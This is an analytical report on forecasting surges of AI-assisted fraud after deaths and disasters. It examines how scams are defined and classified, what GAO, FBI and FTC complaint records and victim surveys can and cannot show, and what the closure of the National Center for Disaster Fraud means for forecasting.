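# Forecasting surges of AI-assisted fraud after deaths and disasters

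## The schemes, the people they target and what a forecast must say

Disaster scams and bereavement scams are crimes in which a stranger uses a recent storm, fire, attack or death to get money or personal data from the people affected. Most of the methods are old, such as a roofer taking a deposit and never coming back, or a caller claiming that a funeral bill is still unpaid. Scammers now also have cheap software for writing messages and faking photographs and voices, which gives police, banks and charities more reason to want to predict the next wave. Whether anyone can do so depends partly on what they are trying to predict, and officials use the basic terms loosely.

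### Scam and fraud

In May 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguished scams from other fraud in *Disaster Assistance Scams*. It defined fraud broadly as any wilful misrepresentation used to obtain something of value. A scam is a type of fraud in which someone deceives or manipulates a person into paying or handing over personal information. For example, a scammer might phone a flooded household, claim to work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and ask for a processing fee. Claiming relief money for damage to a house that doesn't exist is fraud against a government programme, but it isn't a scam.

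A thief who talks a survivor out of her Social Security number and then collects disaster aid in her name has both scammed her and defrauded the government. If the thief instead bought the number after a data breach, only the government was deceived, but the survivor still finds out when she applies that someone has already collected her money. GAO warned that the label "identity theft" in disaster complaints covers both cases, and that an analyst would have to read each complaint to tell them apart.

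US agencies have not settled on a common definition. GAO recommended in April 2025 that the FBI lead an effort to write one. The FBI replied that agencies work under different statutes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it had used the two words interchangeably for decades. So a figure for "disaster fraud" may include both people who cheated FEMA and people who cheated FEMA's applicants, and a forecast built on it would also combine the two.

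GAO defines a disaster scam as one that exploits either a survivor or a person trying to help one. A bereavement scam exploits one person's death and targets family, friends or mourners.

### Survivors, donors and the bereaved

Most frauds target one kind of victim, but the Journal of Accountancy's *A CPA playbook to help prevent disaster fraud* pointed out that disaster fraud targets both the people the event hit and the people who want to help them. Survivors mostly live in a known area, while donors can live anywhere. The bereaved are a third group, which overlaps with the survivors when a disaster kills people.

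GAO listed eight types of disaster scam, and seven of them aim mainly at survivors.

| Type | How it works | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | A thief uses a survivor's name, address and Social Security number to claim aid | Survivors |
| Phishing | An email or website poses as a business or aid service and collects bank details | Survivors, sometimes donors |
| Charity | A fake or misrepresented cause takes donations | Donors |
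| Home repair or contractor | A "contractor" takes a deposit, then does bad work or none | Survivors |
| Mortgage | A "helper" offers to delay payments or stop a foreclosure | Survivors |
| Rental | A listing advertises a home that is not for rent or does not exist | Survivors |
| Insurance | A false insurance representative takes data or money | Survivors |
| Government impersonation | A false official, often from FEMA, demands money or data | Survivors |

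The lopsided list is a poor guide to how many people each type of scheme reaches, since a single charity appeal can reach a whole country. The types also overlap. The FBI's *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025), issued after the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans and during the Los Angeles wildfires, described scammers who pose as relief agencies. Scammers can use the same pose to collect personal data, take donations or defraud an assistance programme.

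AARP's *Criminals Pose as Funeral Home Employees to Steal from Grieving Families*, a guide from the US organisation for older people, describes most of the scams that follow a death. Impostors phone the family as funeral-home staff and say that a card payment failed or that the arrangements need more money. One family sent $2,000 to "Craig", whom their funeral director in Virginia had never employed. In "ghosting", thieves use a dead person's data to open accounts, take out loans or file false tax returns. Romance scammers offer the widowed sympathy to get at their inheritance, and self-styled psychics charge for supernatural comfort. AARP separately described impostors who pose as officials, debt collectors or insurers and claim there is an unpaid bill, an unclaimed benefit or a lapsed policy. O'Connell's *'It's so disgusting'* reported that one widow lost $7,000 after being told that her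 late husband had evaded taxes. The University of Vermont's *Social Media Scams Hope to Elicit Funds from Grieving Families* warned that some scammers also charge mourners for a fake funeral livestream.

Other scammers invent the death. In October 2026 a sheriff's office in Grant County warned of Facebook posts that imitate news reports of a death, with police cars and crime-scene tape, and lead to harmful links, according to KIRO 7's *Sheriff’s office warns of Facebook scam using fake death notices* (2026). Jreij (2026) reported in *Palm Desert senior says email phishing scam faked his death, hacked contacts* that an 80-year-old Californian found his contacts had received an invitation to his funeral. Obituaries and death registers might help to predict calls from false funeral homes, but not scams in which nobody has died.

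### Why these events create an opening

Deaths and disasters both force people to make unfamiliar decisions quickly. A family has days to arrange a funeral. A household with a hole in the roof needs a contractor immediately, when damaged houses outnumber contractors. Scammers add to the time pressure. In June 2023 the FTC warned of callers who threaten to cancel the funeral unless the family pays at once, and a scammer told another client of the Virginia funeral director that the state would take the remains.

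Few survivors have met a FEMA inspector or an insurance adjuster before, so they have nothing to compare an impostor with. GAO's *After A Disaster, Survivors May Get Hit Again By Scammers* (2026) added that a disaster can cut off the electricity and internet survivors need to check whom they are dealing with, while insurers and the federal government send in billions of dollars. Money often changes hands after a death too, through life insurance or an estate.

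Criminals can also use publicly available details. A wrecked house is visible from the road, and an obituary names the dead person and usually the family. Danish police say criminals are using online death notices to find relatives of the dead (Frølich, 2026, *'Det er dybt usmageligt'*). For the same reason, AARP advises families to leave birth dates, maiden names and home addresses out of an obituary.

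Emotion and isolation are harder to measure, but there is some evidence. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Among those who had engaged with the scammer, people who lost money were more likely to have felt under time pressure and to have thought the other party seemed official. People with nobody to discuss the offer with lost money more often, and those who lost money were more often widowed or divorced. The survey covered many kinds of scam, most commonly fake tech support, tax demands and phishing. It therefore supports the idea that emotion and isolation make people more vulnerable to scams, but doesn't show how much a recent death or disaster adds to that vulnerability.

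### What generative AI can produce

Generative AI is software that makes new text, images, sound or video from examples, and a scam is AI-assisted if such software produces any of its material or conversation. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes how criminals use each type of tool. Text tools write and translate messages and website copy, and fill out fake social media profiles. Image tools make identity documents, profile photographs and pictures of disasters for bogus charities. Audio tools make voice clones, which are synthetic speech imitating a particular person, such as a relative in trouble. Video tools can put a false official on a live call, and chatbots can talk to visitors on a fraudulent site. These tools make some standard advice less reliable. GAO's 2026 list of red flags for fake charities, drawn from government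 consumer guidance, still included poor spelling and grammar, which are among the errors the FBI said these tools correct. Even with AI, door-to-door contractor fraud still requires someone to visit, and every scheme needs a way to receive the money. Experiments are needed to measure how much AI material adds to a scammer's power to persuade.

### What a forecast must name

GAO wrote that scams will probably increase as natural disasters become more frequent. That is very likely right, but it is too vague for a call centre to plan shifts around. A useful forecast has to include the timing, number, targets and methods of the scams.

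A forecast must give a start and an end for the surge. GAO found that disaster scams can begin right after a disaster and continue for months or years, depending on how long repairs take. Flood repairs are usually faster than rebuilding after a fire, which can take two to three years. Scammers posing as a funeral home have to call while the family still expects a bill.

"How many" needs a unit and a baseline. The unit might be attempts, complaints or dollars, which need not rise or fall together. Scams happen every day, so a surge is a rise above the level expected without the event. "Against whom" separates the homeowner in the flood zone from the donor two thousand miles away, because different people can warn them. "By what method" determines who can act, since a bank can hold a transfer but can't stop a roofer from taking cash. A forecast with all four parts might read: in the four weeks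 after landfall, at least 50 newly registered domains (web addresses only days or weeks old) carrying the storm's name will ask the public for donations. The number is invented, but someone could check a claim of this form and find it wrong.

Exposure means being approached by a scammer, whether or not anything is lost. If every household on a street gets the same fake parcel text, they are all exposed, including those that delete it. Susceptibility is how likely a person is to comply once approached. If two of fifty households pay, susceptibility to that text is 4%. In DeLiema and colleagues' sample, where everyone had been exposed, 47% did not engage, 30% engaged but lost nothing and 23% lost money. The share who lost money was 11% for approaches by phone and 53% for those on social media. People who report scams are not typical, so these aren't rates for the public, but the gap is large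 enough that a forecast that gets the contact method wrong will probably get the losses wrong too.

Statistics offices draw the line between the two terms differently. In its March 2026 release, *Personal Fraud*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics counts a person as having experienced a scam only if they responded, for instance by opening a link or asking for more information. By that measure, the rate for 2024–25 was 2.7%. A survey that asked who had received a scam message would find a much higher rate in the same population.

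Complaints sit at the end of a chain:

complaints = people affected × share approached × share who comply × share who report

Suppose a hurricane displaces 100,000 people, scammers approach 60% of them and 5% of those comply, making 3,000 victims. In the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026), 13.7% of fraud and scam victims had made an official report to police or to the national reporting portal. At that rate, the 3,000 victims would make 411 complaints. If a publicity campaign raised the reporting rate to 20%, complaints would rise to 600 with no increase in scams. AI could raise the share of people approached by making messages cheaper, or the share who comply by making them more convincing, and the number of complaints alone would not show which had happened.

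Reporting delay is the time between a scam and its appearance in complaint records. If a thief uses a stolen card on the 2nd and the owner sees the charge on a statement on the 30th, the record starts four weeks late. Some disaster scams are reported late because victims take time to recognize them. A homeowner may need weeks to conclude that the roofer isn't coming back. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it is meant to prevent. A noon forecast of hail at 6 p.m. gives a driver six hours to put the car away.

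The base rate is the share of all the cases examined that are fraudulent, and precision is the share of the flagged cases that are. If one airport bag in a thousand contains a knife, the base rate is 0.1%; if staff open fifty bags and find one knife, their precision is 2%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fraudulent websites and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 new websites that mention a hurricane are fraudulent, the filter flags 90 fraudulent sites and 495 honest ones, for a precision of about 15%. If 1,000 are fraudulent, it flags 900 fraudulent sites and 450 honest ones, and precision rises to 67%. A screening tool that does well in a test where half the sites are fake may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a real relief effort.

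No single source measures every link in that chain, so each kind of evidence has to be considered separately. Complaint records have dates and amounts, but they cover only people who complained, and those people can mention AI only if they noticed it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly summary from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Surveys reach people who never complained, but they rely on memory. Counts of websites and accounts can pick up an attempt within days, but they usually don't show whether anyone paid. Case reports describe the method in detail but don't show how common it is. Experiments can isolate how much AI adds to susceptibility, though their volunteers have rarely just lost a home or a spouse. Statistical models can be used to combine these kinds of evidence, and the record of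 past warnings shows their lead time and precision in actual emergencies.

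## Complaint records and prosecutions

Complaint records contain dates, places and amounts, which are much of what a forecaster wants. For twenty years the United States also had an office that filed them by disaster. The National Center for Disaster Fraud (NCDF) began in 2005 as a command post in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, because officials expected what the Justice Department called "unprecedented fraud" against the relief money for Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma. More than 20 federal agencies took part. The centre later accepted complaints about any natural or man-made disaster, and during the pandemic about crimes connected with Covid-19. The department closed it on 31 March 2026.

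### From hotline to referral

A survivor could phone NCDF at any hour or fill in a form on its website. Investigators read the complaint and checked whether another agency was already pursuing the same suspect, a step known as de-confliction. If the complaint seemed to merit it, they referred it to a federal, state or local agency with jurisdiction. The Justice Department's *Mission* page called the hotline, in essence, "a national 911 for disaster fraud", although NCDF usually passed complaints to other agencies rather than sending out responders.

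Insurance Journal (2016) reported that by October 2016 NCDF had received more than 68,000 complaints about more than 40 disasters and had referred over 50,000 of them. At the same briefing, US attorney Walt Green said typical complaints involved residents who had obtained emergency aid by fraud, contractors who had cheated homeowners, and other scams on survivors. NCDF's totals therefore include both scams and fraud against the government.

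Even the size of the archive is uncertain. The Justice Department's *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026) gives a lifetime total of more than a million complaints. The department's *About The National Center for Disaster Fraud*, an archived page last updated one day later, gives a total of over 220,000. The smaller number may be old, or the larger one may include pandemic tips and calls that the smaller one leaves out. The lifetime total can't be used as a baseline because the two figures differ by a factor of more than four.

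### Two years of referred complaints

GAO provides the best breakdown of complaints by type. It covers complaints that NCDF received in 2023 and 2024 and then referred, leaves out the pandemic, and counts only the labels that seemed to GAO's analysts to fit disaster scams. Of these labels, 2,167 (about 86%) were for identity theft, 120 for home repair or contractors, 90 for insurance, 68 for impersonating the government and 63 for charity.

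These figures don't reliably show the number of scams, or even the proportions between types. GAO looked only at referred complaints, because those were likely to contain enough detail for law enforcement to act on, so the count probably leaves out callers who could give few details. One complaint could also carry several labels, so a thief who posed as an insurance adjuster to get a Social Security number might appear under both insurance and identity theft. NCDF staff had no precise definitions and could file a complaint under "other fraud" or "cybercrime", where GAO's search would have missed it. Some of the complaints labelled identity theft concern stolen data rather than scams.

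Another reason to expect identity theft to dominate is that the relief system can expose it even if the victim has noticed nothing. In July 2026, after Tropical Storm Arthur, Louisiana's state emergency office warned residents in *Be Alert to Fraud After a Disaster* (GOHSEP, 2026) that a FEMA inspector might visit the home of someone who had never applied for aid. Such a visit means that a thief may have applied in the resident's name. Donors get no comparable warning, so someone who gives $50 to an invented hurricane fund may never learn that it was fake. The ratio of 2,167 to 63 therefore reflects how easily each kind of fraud comes to light as well as how often it happens.

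The contractor figure looks far too low for a different reason. Many people cheated by a roofer presumably call the sheriff or the state licensing board and never hear of a national hotline. One man in Sarasota County, Florida, signed more than 38 contracts with residents after Hurricane Ian and did none of the work. His contracts equal almost a third of the 120 contractor complaints that NCDF referred from the whole country in two years.

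According to GAO, some victims don't report fraud because they feel ashamed, fear judgment, doubt that a report will help, don't know where to send it or can't face the paperwork. These reasons are familiar from other kinds of fraud, but some probably weigh more heavily on someone who is also living in a motel and arguing with an insurer. Surveys suggest that scammers approach millions of survivors.

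### Complaints after named disasters

NCDF recorded the disaster each complaint concerned, which the larger complaint systems don't usually do, and officials sometimes gave the count for a single event. By 7 October 2016, the centre had more than 1,200 complaints about the floods in south Louisiana that August, about eight weeks after they happened. The Washington Times (2017) reported that it had 400 complaints after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma by mid-September 2017, less than three weeks after Harvey reached Texas.

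That is roughly 150 complaints a week after the floods and 130 a week after the hurricanes, although the two hurricanes affected far more people. People without power or shelter may not file complaints in the first three weeks. Louisianans may also have known the centre better, since it was on the Louisiana State University campus in Baton Rouge. The early count did not reflect the scale of the disaster.

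NCDF's running totals show the longer trend, though only roughly. The total passed 68,000 by October 2016 and 70,000 by September 2017, an increase of about 180 complaints a month. By January 2019 it was over 92,000, according to an archived Justice Department page. That is about 22,000 more complaints in sixteen months, or nearly 1,400 a month, in a period that included the aftermath of Harvey, Irma and several later disasters. The 400 complaints of mid-September 2017 were less than 2% of that increase.

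Rounding is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise, so complaints very probably did surge. But the totals aren't split by type, and either false claims on FEMA or fake contractors could have raised them. The dates are also uncertain, because officials may not have updated the web page for months. The next total may be an example, since the Justice Department page for December 2020 still gave only "over 100,000" after most of a year in which the centre was also taking complaints about Covid-19.

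Nobody can extend this series past the hotline's closure. The Justice Department said it closed the hotline because many partner agencies now run their own, data analysis has given investigators better tools, and the move would save more than $600,000 a year. Its *National Center for Disaster Fraud (NCDF)* page now directs victims to separate offices, including the inspectors general of several departments, the FTC, the postal inspectors, the FBI and the local police. GAO found that staff at the Louisiana university still answer hotlines for more than ten federal agencies and that some of those calls concern disasters, but they are mixed in with other allegations of waste and abuse.

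The hurricane season of 2026 was therefore the first since Katrina without a central count. *DOJ Launches National Fraud Detection Center to Strengthen Oversight of Taxpayer-Funded Programs* (2026), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, describes a new body that the department announced in August. The centre deals with fraud on government programmes. It may well catch thieves who claim aid in a survivor's name, but fake charities steal from donors and fake roofers steal from homeowners, not from federal programmes.

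### How long the scams go on

The cases that GAO collected bear out its finding that disaster scams can go on for months or years, at least for contractors.

| Disaster | When the scam took place | What the offender took | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California wildfires, 2018 | During rebuilding | $17,000 from a construction company, using another contractor's licence number | 7 years 8 months |
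| Hurricane Michael, October 2018 | In the following months | Most of the millions that an insurer paid out for a damaged church | Almost 20 years |
| Hurricane Ian, September 2022 | January to April 2023 | Over $100,000 in deposits from Florida residents | 5 years, $212,418 restitution |
| Hurricane Ian, September 2022 | January 2024 | Over $100,000 from seven victims found through social media | 5 years |

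The Sarasota contractor worked between three and seven months after Ian. He took deposits of $1,500 to $15,000 for carports, screen rooms and sheds, and pleaded no contest to 37 counts of grand theft, 31 of them against people aged 65 or over. People tend to replace carports and screen rooms once the roof is sound and some money has come in, which may be why he was still finding customers in April. The second Ian case came about fifteen months after the storm. The church case was partly insurance fraud. The offender posed as a public adjuster, who negotiates claims for policyholders, and submitted inflated repair claims and forged documents.

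Four convictions are too few to show how the timing of such fraud is distributed, and GAO chose them as illustrations. But a forecast limited to the month after landfall would have missed both Ian cases. The convictions also suggest that contractor scams follow repair work more closely than the storm. If so, a forecaster should track when insurers pay claims and when building permits are issued.

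A long, low rise is also harder to detect than a sharp one. The FTC received 81,925 reports about home improvement and repair in 2024, or about 6,800 a month nationwide. Suppose a hurricane led to 240 extra reports. If they all came in one month, they would add 3.5% to that month's national total, and an analyst looking only at the affected counties would see them at once. Spread over two years, they would add ten a month, too few to notice in the national series.

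Identity theft can continue after repairs are finished because a stolen Social Security number remains usable. Victims may not learn of the theft until weeks after the thief has applied for aid. In 2017 NCDF's acting director, Corey Amundson, told The Washington Times that if Katrina was a guide, the authorities would be "fighting this for a decade after". He was probably right about the workload, but investigations and trials can run on for years after the last victim has paid, so a decade of cases doesn't mean the scams themselves lasted that long.

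### Charity fraud in the national totals

The two national systems, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network, receive far more complaints than NCDF did, but neither normally marks complaints as disaster-related. The nearest category is charity, and the figures for it differ widely.

| Record | Period | What it covers | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
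| NCDF, counted by GAO | 2023–2024 | Referred complaints labelled charity fraud | 63 | Not given |
| FBI public warning | 2024 | Fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns | Over 4,500 | About $96 million |
| FBI annual report | 2025 | Complaints with charity as their crime type | 662 | $7.9 million |
| FTC data book | 2024 | Reports about charitable solicitations | 11,019 | Not given |

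The FTC's count comes from its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). Forbes México's *EU refuerza alertas por estafas ligadas con donaciones a Venezuela* (2026), a report on fake appeals for Venezuela, attributed a separate figure to the FTC of about $200 million a year lost to charity scams.

Charity fraud almost certainly did not fall by more than 90% in 2025, a year that began with the New Orleans attack and the Los Angeles fires, though a comparison of the two FBI rows would show that drop. The FBI introduced charity as a crime type only in 2025 and has no figures under that label for 2023 or 2024. The 2024 number covers a wider group of schemes, including crowdfunding. The FBI also assigns each complaint a single crime type, so an analyst might reasonably file a fake wildfire fundraiser under phishing. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 complaints have no listed type, since the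 types in the FBI's table add up to about 768,000 of the 1,008,597 total.

The charity category is also small enough that a few people's losses can shift its totals. People aged 60 and over filed 126 of the 662 complaints but reported 44% of the losses. Complainants in their twenties lost about $915,000, more than the roughly $831,000 lost by everyone aged 30 to 59, most likely because one or two people in their twenties lost a great deal.

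The FTC's data have different problems, the worst of which affects reports about contractors. The agency sorts reports into fraud, identity theft and "other", and it puts all home improvement reports under "other". A roofer who takes a deposit after a hailstorm and disappears therefore adds nothing to the headline fraud figure, which the FTC put at about $16 billion for 2025, the highest on record and about a quarter more than in 2024. Reports about funeral services numbered 1,233 in 2024, the fewest of the 29 categories. Calls from people posing as funeral homes may well be counted among the 845,806 reports of impostors instead, since those include people posing as well-known businesses.

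Only 38% of the fraud reports in 2024 mentioned a loss. Many people report scams they spotted in order to warn others, so the count includes both victims and people who only encountered a scam. The FTC doesn't verify the reports, and it dates them by when the consumer reported. Some contributing agencies send theirs in after the year has ended, so recent counts are too low, a bias that statistical models can partly correct. The FTC also deletes reports older than five years, so nobody can now search the individual reports from 2017 for mentions of Hurricane Harvey. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cited an FTC official, Greisman, who called reported losses a fraction of the real ones, even with nearly 180 sources feeding the database.

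Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million. The FTC, which counts separately, recorded a smaller rise in losses, from $789 million to about $920 million. This category includes scammers who pose as FEMA officials. Because ordinary impostor fraud is growing so fast, comparing the months after a hurricane with the same months a year earlier would show a surge even if no scammer had mentioned the storm. An analyst would have to compare the affected counties with similar counties elsewhere.

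Complaint records can't confirm or refute the often-repeated claim that 5–10% of disaster donations go to fraud, because neither the FBI nor the FTC collects the total amount donated. Reported losses may also be far below actual losses. If donors gave $500 million after a hurricane and reported losing $2 million to fake charities, the reported share would be 0.4%. The true share could still be 5%, or $25 million, if donors reported only 8% of their losses, and many victims of charity scams never learn they were defrauded. A forecaster would need other evidence to use 5–10% as a base rate.

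### What the AI label records

The FBI published figures on AI-related crime for the first time in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, about 71%.

The label is what the FBI calls a descriptor, a tag that it adds after choosing the crime type. The FBI defines this one as meaning that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it depends on what the complainant wrote. A woman who loses $300 to a flood appeal with an AI-generated photograph will not mention AI if she thought the photograph was real. A man who put his savings into a bogus "AI trading robot" probably will, although the scammer may not have used AI at all. The tag can therefore miss scams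 that used AI and include scams that did not. The FBI stresses the missed cases, which are likely to be the larger error for charity appeals because scammers want the generated material in them to go unnoticed.

Only 19 of the charity complaints (2.9%) carried the AI tag, with losses of $531,455. The share for all complaints was 2.2%, but 19 cases are too few for the difference to be meaningful. Among government impersonation complaints, 260 of 32,424 (0.8%) carried the tag, which seems implausibly low for a crime that depends on official-looking letters and confident voices. The FBI's breakdown gives no crime type for about 8,900 AI-tagged complaints, which may include more charity cases.

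The FBI has no comparable figure for 2024, so there is no trend yet. The 2026 figures will very probably be higher, and part of the rise will come from victims who have learned to suspect AI and analysts who have become used to applying the AI tag. A forecast based on this series that AI-assisted disaster scams will double could therefore appear to come true even if the number of scams did not increase.

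### Scams that prosecutors rarely reach

Convictions are the best-documented cases, since a court has tested the facts, but they are a lopsided sample. GAO's investigators searched news databases and government press releases for 2023 to 2025 and added some earlier cases. The contractors they found had dealt with people in one area, often under signed contracts, and could be traced and arrested. Businesses with a fixed address are easier still. After Hurricane Helene, Georgia's attorney general settled with two petrol stations accused of overcharging, for $10,000 and $7,255. (Overcharging is an offence under many state laws, but it isn't a scam in the sense used here unless the seller also deceives the buyer.)

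Small losses tend to be the first to go unprosecuted. A representative of one state attorney general's office told GAO that investigating a scam can cost more than the scam took, in which case the scam may never meet the threshold for opening an investigation. The Sarasota deposits were each modest, but 38 contracts in one county added up to a case worth over $100,000. A fake charity that takes $50 from each of 2,000 donors collects about the same sum, but its victims may be spread across every state, with no more than a few dozen in any one prosecutor's jurisdiction.

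Disasters bring an influx of complaints. Officials said they have to pick those most likely to lead to a prosecution, and some get no follow-up at all. Many complaints are second-hand or give no way to identify the suspect. City, county, state and federal offices all want to help and sometimes duplicate each other's work. Cases that do proceed often end in administrative or civil proceedings in lower courts, which a search of federal press releases is unlikely to find.

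Foreign scammers are especially hard to prosecute. Some state officials told GAO that they weren't equipped to identify the people who run sophisticated online charity and phishing scams from abroad, and that they couldn't extradite them. Federal officials said that invented identities, fake websites and fast electronic payments hide who the scammer is. Generative AI is also most useful for these scams, because they consist entirely of text, images and a payment page.

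A lack of AI in court records is not evidence that scammers aren't using it. The one AI example among GAO's enforcement cases involved copies of a state's emergency website, some with an AI-generated image of the US vice president. State officials got the sites taken down and determined that the scheme had started overseas, but the case ended without a defendant, and they never learned whether anyone had donated.

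## Surveys and long-term studies of victims

Most fraud victims never appear in complaint records. In a 2025 AARP survey of the US public, only 21% of victims had told the local police, and 14% had told the FBI or the FTC. Surveys can reach victims who didn't report, as well as people who recognized the scam and deleted the message. They give a rough idea of how many disaster survivors scammers approach. They conflict on whether grief makes a person easier to defraud, and the study best placed to answer that question found almost no effect.

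### How many survivors scammers reach

The US Census Bureau runs the Household Pulse Survey, an experimental survey designed for quick results. Between 25 June and 22 July 2024, the Bureau asked adults displaced by a disaster in the past year what had happened to them in the month that followed. GAO calculated from the published results that 61.5% to 77.3% of them had encountered a possible scam offer within that month. That is 1.9 to 2.7 million people, out of 3 to 3.9 million displaced.

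The Bureau's figure measures exposure to scams, not losses, so it includes both people who turned away a fake FEMA inspector and people who paid one. If scammers approached 70,000 people after a hurricane, there would be 700 victims if 1% complied and 7,000 if 10% did. The figure can't show which estimate is closer.

GAO's range also allows only for sampling error, and other errors may be larger. The Bureau invited more than a million households and got 70,429 responses, a weighted response rate of 6.5%. People who have had weeks of scam texts may ignore the invitation, which would lower the estimate, while people angry about a fake contractor may be glad to answer, which would raise it. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Displaced adults are only a little over 1% of the adult population, so the percentage is probably based on fewer than a thousand people. The Bureau warns that its experimental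 data may not meet its usual standards.

The figure has no baseline, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. AARP estimated that nine in ten US adults encountered at least one fraud attempt in 2020, and 70% had heard from someone claiming that their car warranty was about to expire. Some displaced people would have received a scam call that month even if the storm had missed them. To measure a surge, the Bureau would have to ask the same question of people in similar places that no disaster had hit. The question also covers only the first month, although contractor scams can start much later.

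AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, published a figure that looks much lower. *More than One-Third of Americans Have Experienced Fraudulent Activities After Being Affected* (2025) reported that 37% of Americans had experienced fraud after a natural disaster affected them personally or professionally. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,093 adults online in June 2025.

Working out what the 37% is a share of takes some arithmetic, because AICPA published two different sets of percentages for the same eight types of fraud. The July press release gives 14% for identity theft and 8% for contractor fraud, while AICPA's August guide, *How to Spot and Avoid Fraud After a Natural Disaster* (2025), gives 23% and 16%. The guide describes its percentages as shares of the people who had experienced such fraud. That can't be right if 37% of adults had experienced it, because 14% of all adults would then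 be 38% of the victims, not 23%.

The July percentages for all eight types add up to 84 and the August ones to 157, a ratio of 0.53. According to GAO, about 53% of adults in the poll had ever been affected by a natural disaster. So the July figures are almost certainly shares of all adults, and the August figures are shares of adults ever affected by a disaster. The 37% comes with the July figures, and it equals about 70% of those affected.

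That is almost the same as the middle of the Census range, but the two surveys measured different things. The Census Bureau asked recently displaced people about one month, while Harris asked about a lifetime and included people whose only connection with the disaster was through their work. The Census question covered possible offers, while Harris asked what fraud people had experienced. Even so, the Harris question does not seem to have been stricter, since its "vendor fraud" category included price gouging and some of its other categories included bogus threats and offers.

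An AARP survey is further evidence that AICPA's respondents interpreted "experienced" loosely. In April 2026, AARP estimated that about 103 million US adults, or nearly four in ten, had ever experienced fraud of any kind. If 37% of adults had lost money to fraud after a disaster, that group would include nearly every fraud victim in the country. AICPA's respondents must have counted many things that AARP's did not, probably including failed attempts.

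GAO accepted both surveys only as "testimonial evidence on the potential prevalence" of disaster scams, which seems fair. The Harris respondents were not a random sample, and GAO warned against using the poll to compare types of scam, so its figures of 10% for charity fraud and 8% for contractor fraud don't show which is more common. Together, the two surveys support the modest claim that most people displaced by a disaster will encounter something that looks like a scam within weeks.

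### Stressful events and the people who lose money

Fraud warnings often say that grief lowers people's guard. That claim is most often based on a survey that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted for AARP in October and November 2020. Using a panel designed to represent the US population, NORC described 26 common scams to more than 9,000 adults, calling them marketplace "scenarios" rather than scams. It asked which ones they had encountered and whether they had spent money as a result.

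That wording probably led the survey to count victims who would never have called themselves victims. It may also have counted some satisfied customers, since a person can answer a call about a car warranty and buy a real one. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Moment's Notice* that 15% of the sample had lost money in the past year. The researchers compared 1,085 people who had lost money with 2,195 who had encountered a scam and lost nothing. Those who had lost money reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, against 1.9 for the others, as well as less support from their families and stronger emotions during the encounter.

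The events included deaths in the family, job loss and loneliness. AARP suggested that coping with such events uses up mental capacity that a person would otherwise use to spot a fraud. A man convicted of investment fraud told AARP that he would get targets to tell him their life story, and once he had heard about a husband's illness he would keep bringing the conversation back to it.

The survey found that people who lost money had experienced about twice as many stressful events on average as those who did not. Public News Service (2021) misreported this as showing that people under stress were twice as likely to be scammed. A minority of people with very many stressful events could produce the same averages. The averages also can't show how much a death in the family adds to anyone's risk, because someone who was lonely and out of work but not bereaved would still score two.

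Even the link with stress in general has at least three explanations besides the one AARP prefers. One is reverse causation, since losing your savings to a scammer can cause debt, quarrels and isolation, all of which are stressful. A 2026 review, *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, collected studies from several continents in which fraud victims had more distress, depression and anxiety than other people. AARP's own results illustrate the problem. Victims were more likely than non-victims to have frozen their credit and to use a different password for every account. These precautions are unlikely to invite fraud, and AARP acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether people had taken them before or after losing money.

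Reverse causation can't explain a link between bereavement and fraud, because being scammed doesn't cause a relative's death. But recall bias, a difference in how well two groups remember the same kind of thing, could affect reports of deaths as well. A woman who sent $3,000 to a false debt collector has probably gone over that month many times and remembers that it was just after a relative's funeral. Her neighbour, who hung up on the same man, has no reason to link the call to a bereavement, and may leave out an aunt's death when an interviewer asks about the past year.

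The remaining explanation is that victims encounter more scams. Victims in the AARP survey had encountered about 11 of the 26 scams in the past year, and non-victims about seven. If each scam had the same 2% chance of working on everyone, someone who encountered seven would have a 13% chance of losing money at least once, and someone who encountered 11 would have a 20% chance. Some of the gap between victims and non-victims must come from this difference in exposure.

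A widow could also lose money to scams more often simply because an obituary makes her easy to find and more scammers contact her, even if her judgement is unchanged. In that case, families should put less in the obituary and screen their calls. If bereavement makes her more susceptible, someone should sit with her when she pays the bills.

### Following the same people for years

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by interviewing the same people every year, which shows whether the stressful event or the fraud came first. The Rush Memory and Aging Project does this with older people in the Chicago area. Sur, DeLiema and Brown (2024), in *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization*, summarised their 2021 analysis of 1,272 participants aged 65 or over with no known dementia when they enrolled.

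Every year the participants said whether they had fallen victim to fraud in the past year, and reported any negative life events. They also rated their agreement with five statements, for example, that they usually hear telemarketers out. The researchers turned these ratings into a scam susceptibility score from 1 to 7, which averaged 2.7. About a quarter of the participants reported fraud at least once during the study.

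Negative life events did not predict reported fraud in later years. Each additional event was associated with a susceptibility score only 0.016 points higher, so it would take seven or eight events to match the rise in the average score over seven years, from 2.53 to 2.65. The association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for social variables and cognitive status.

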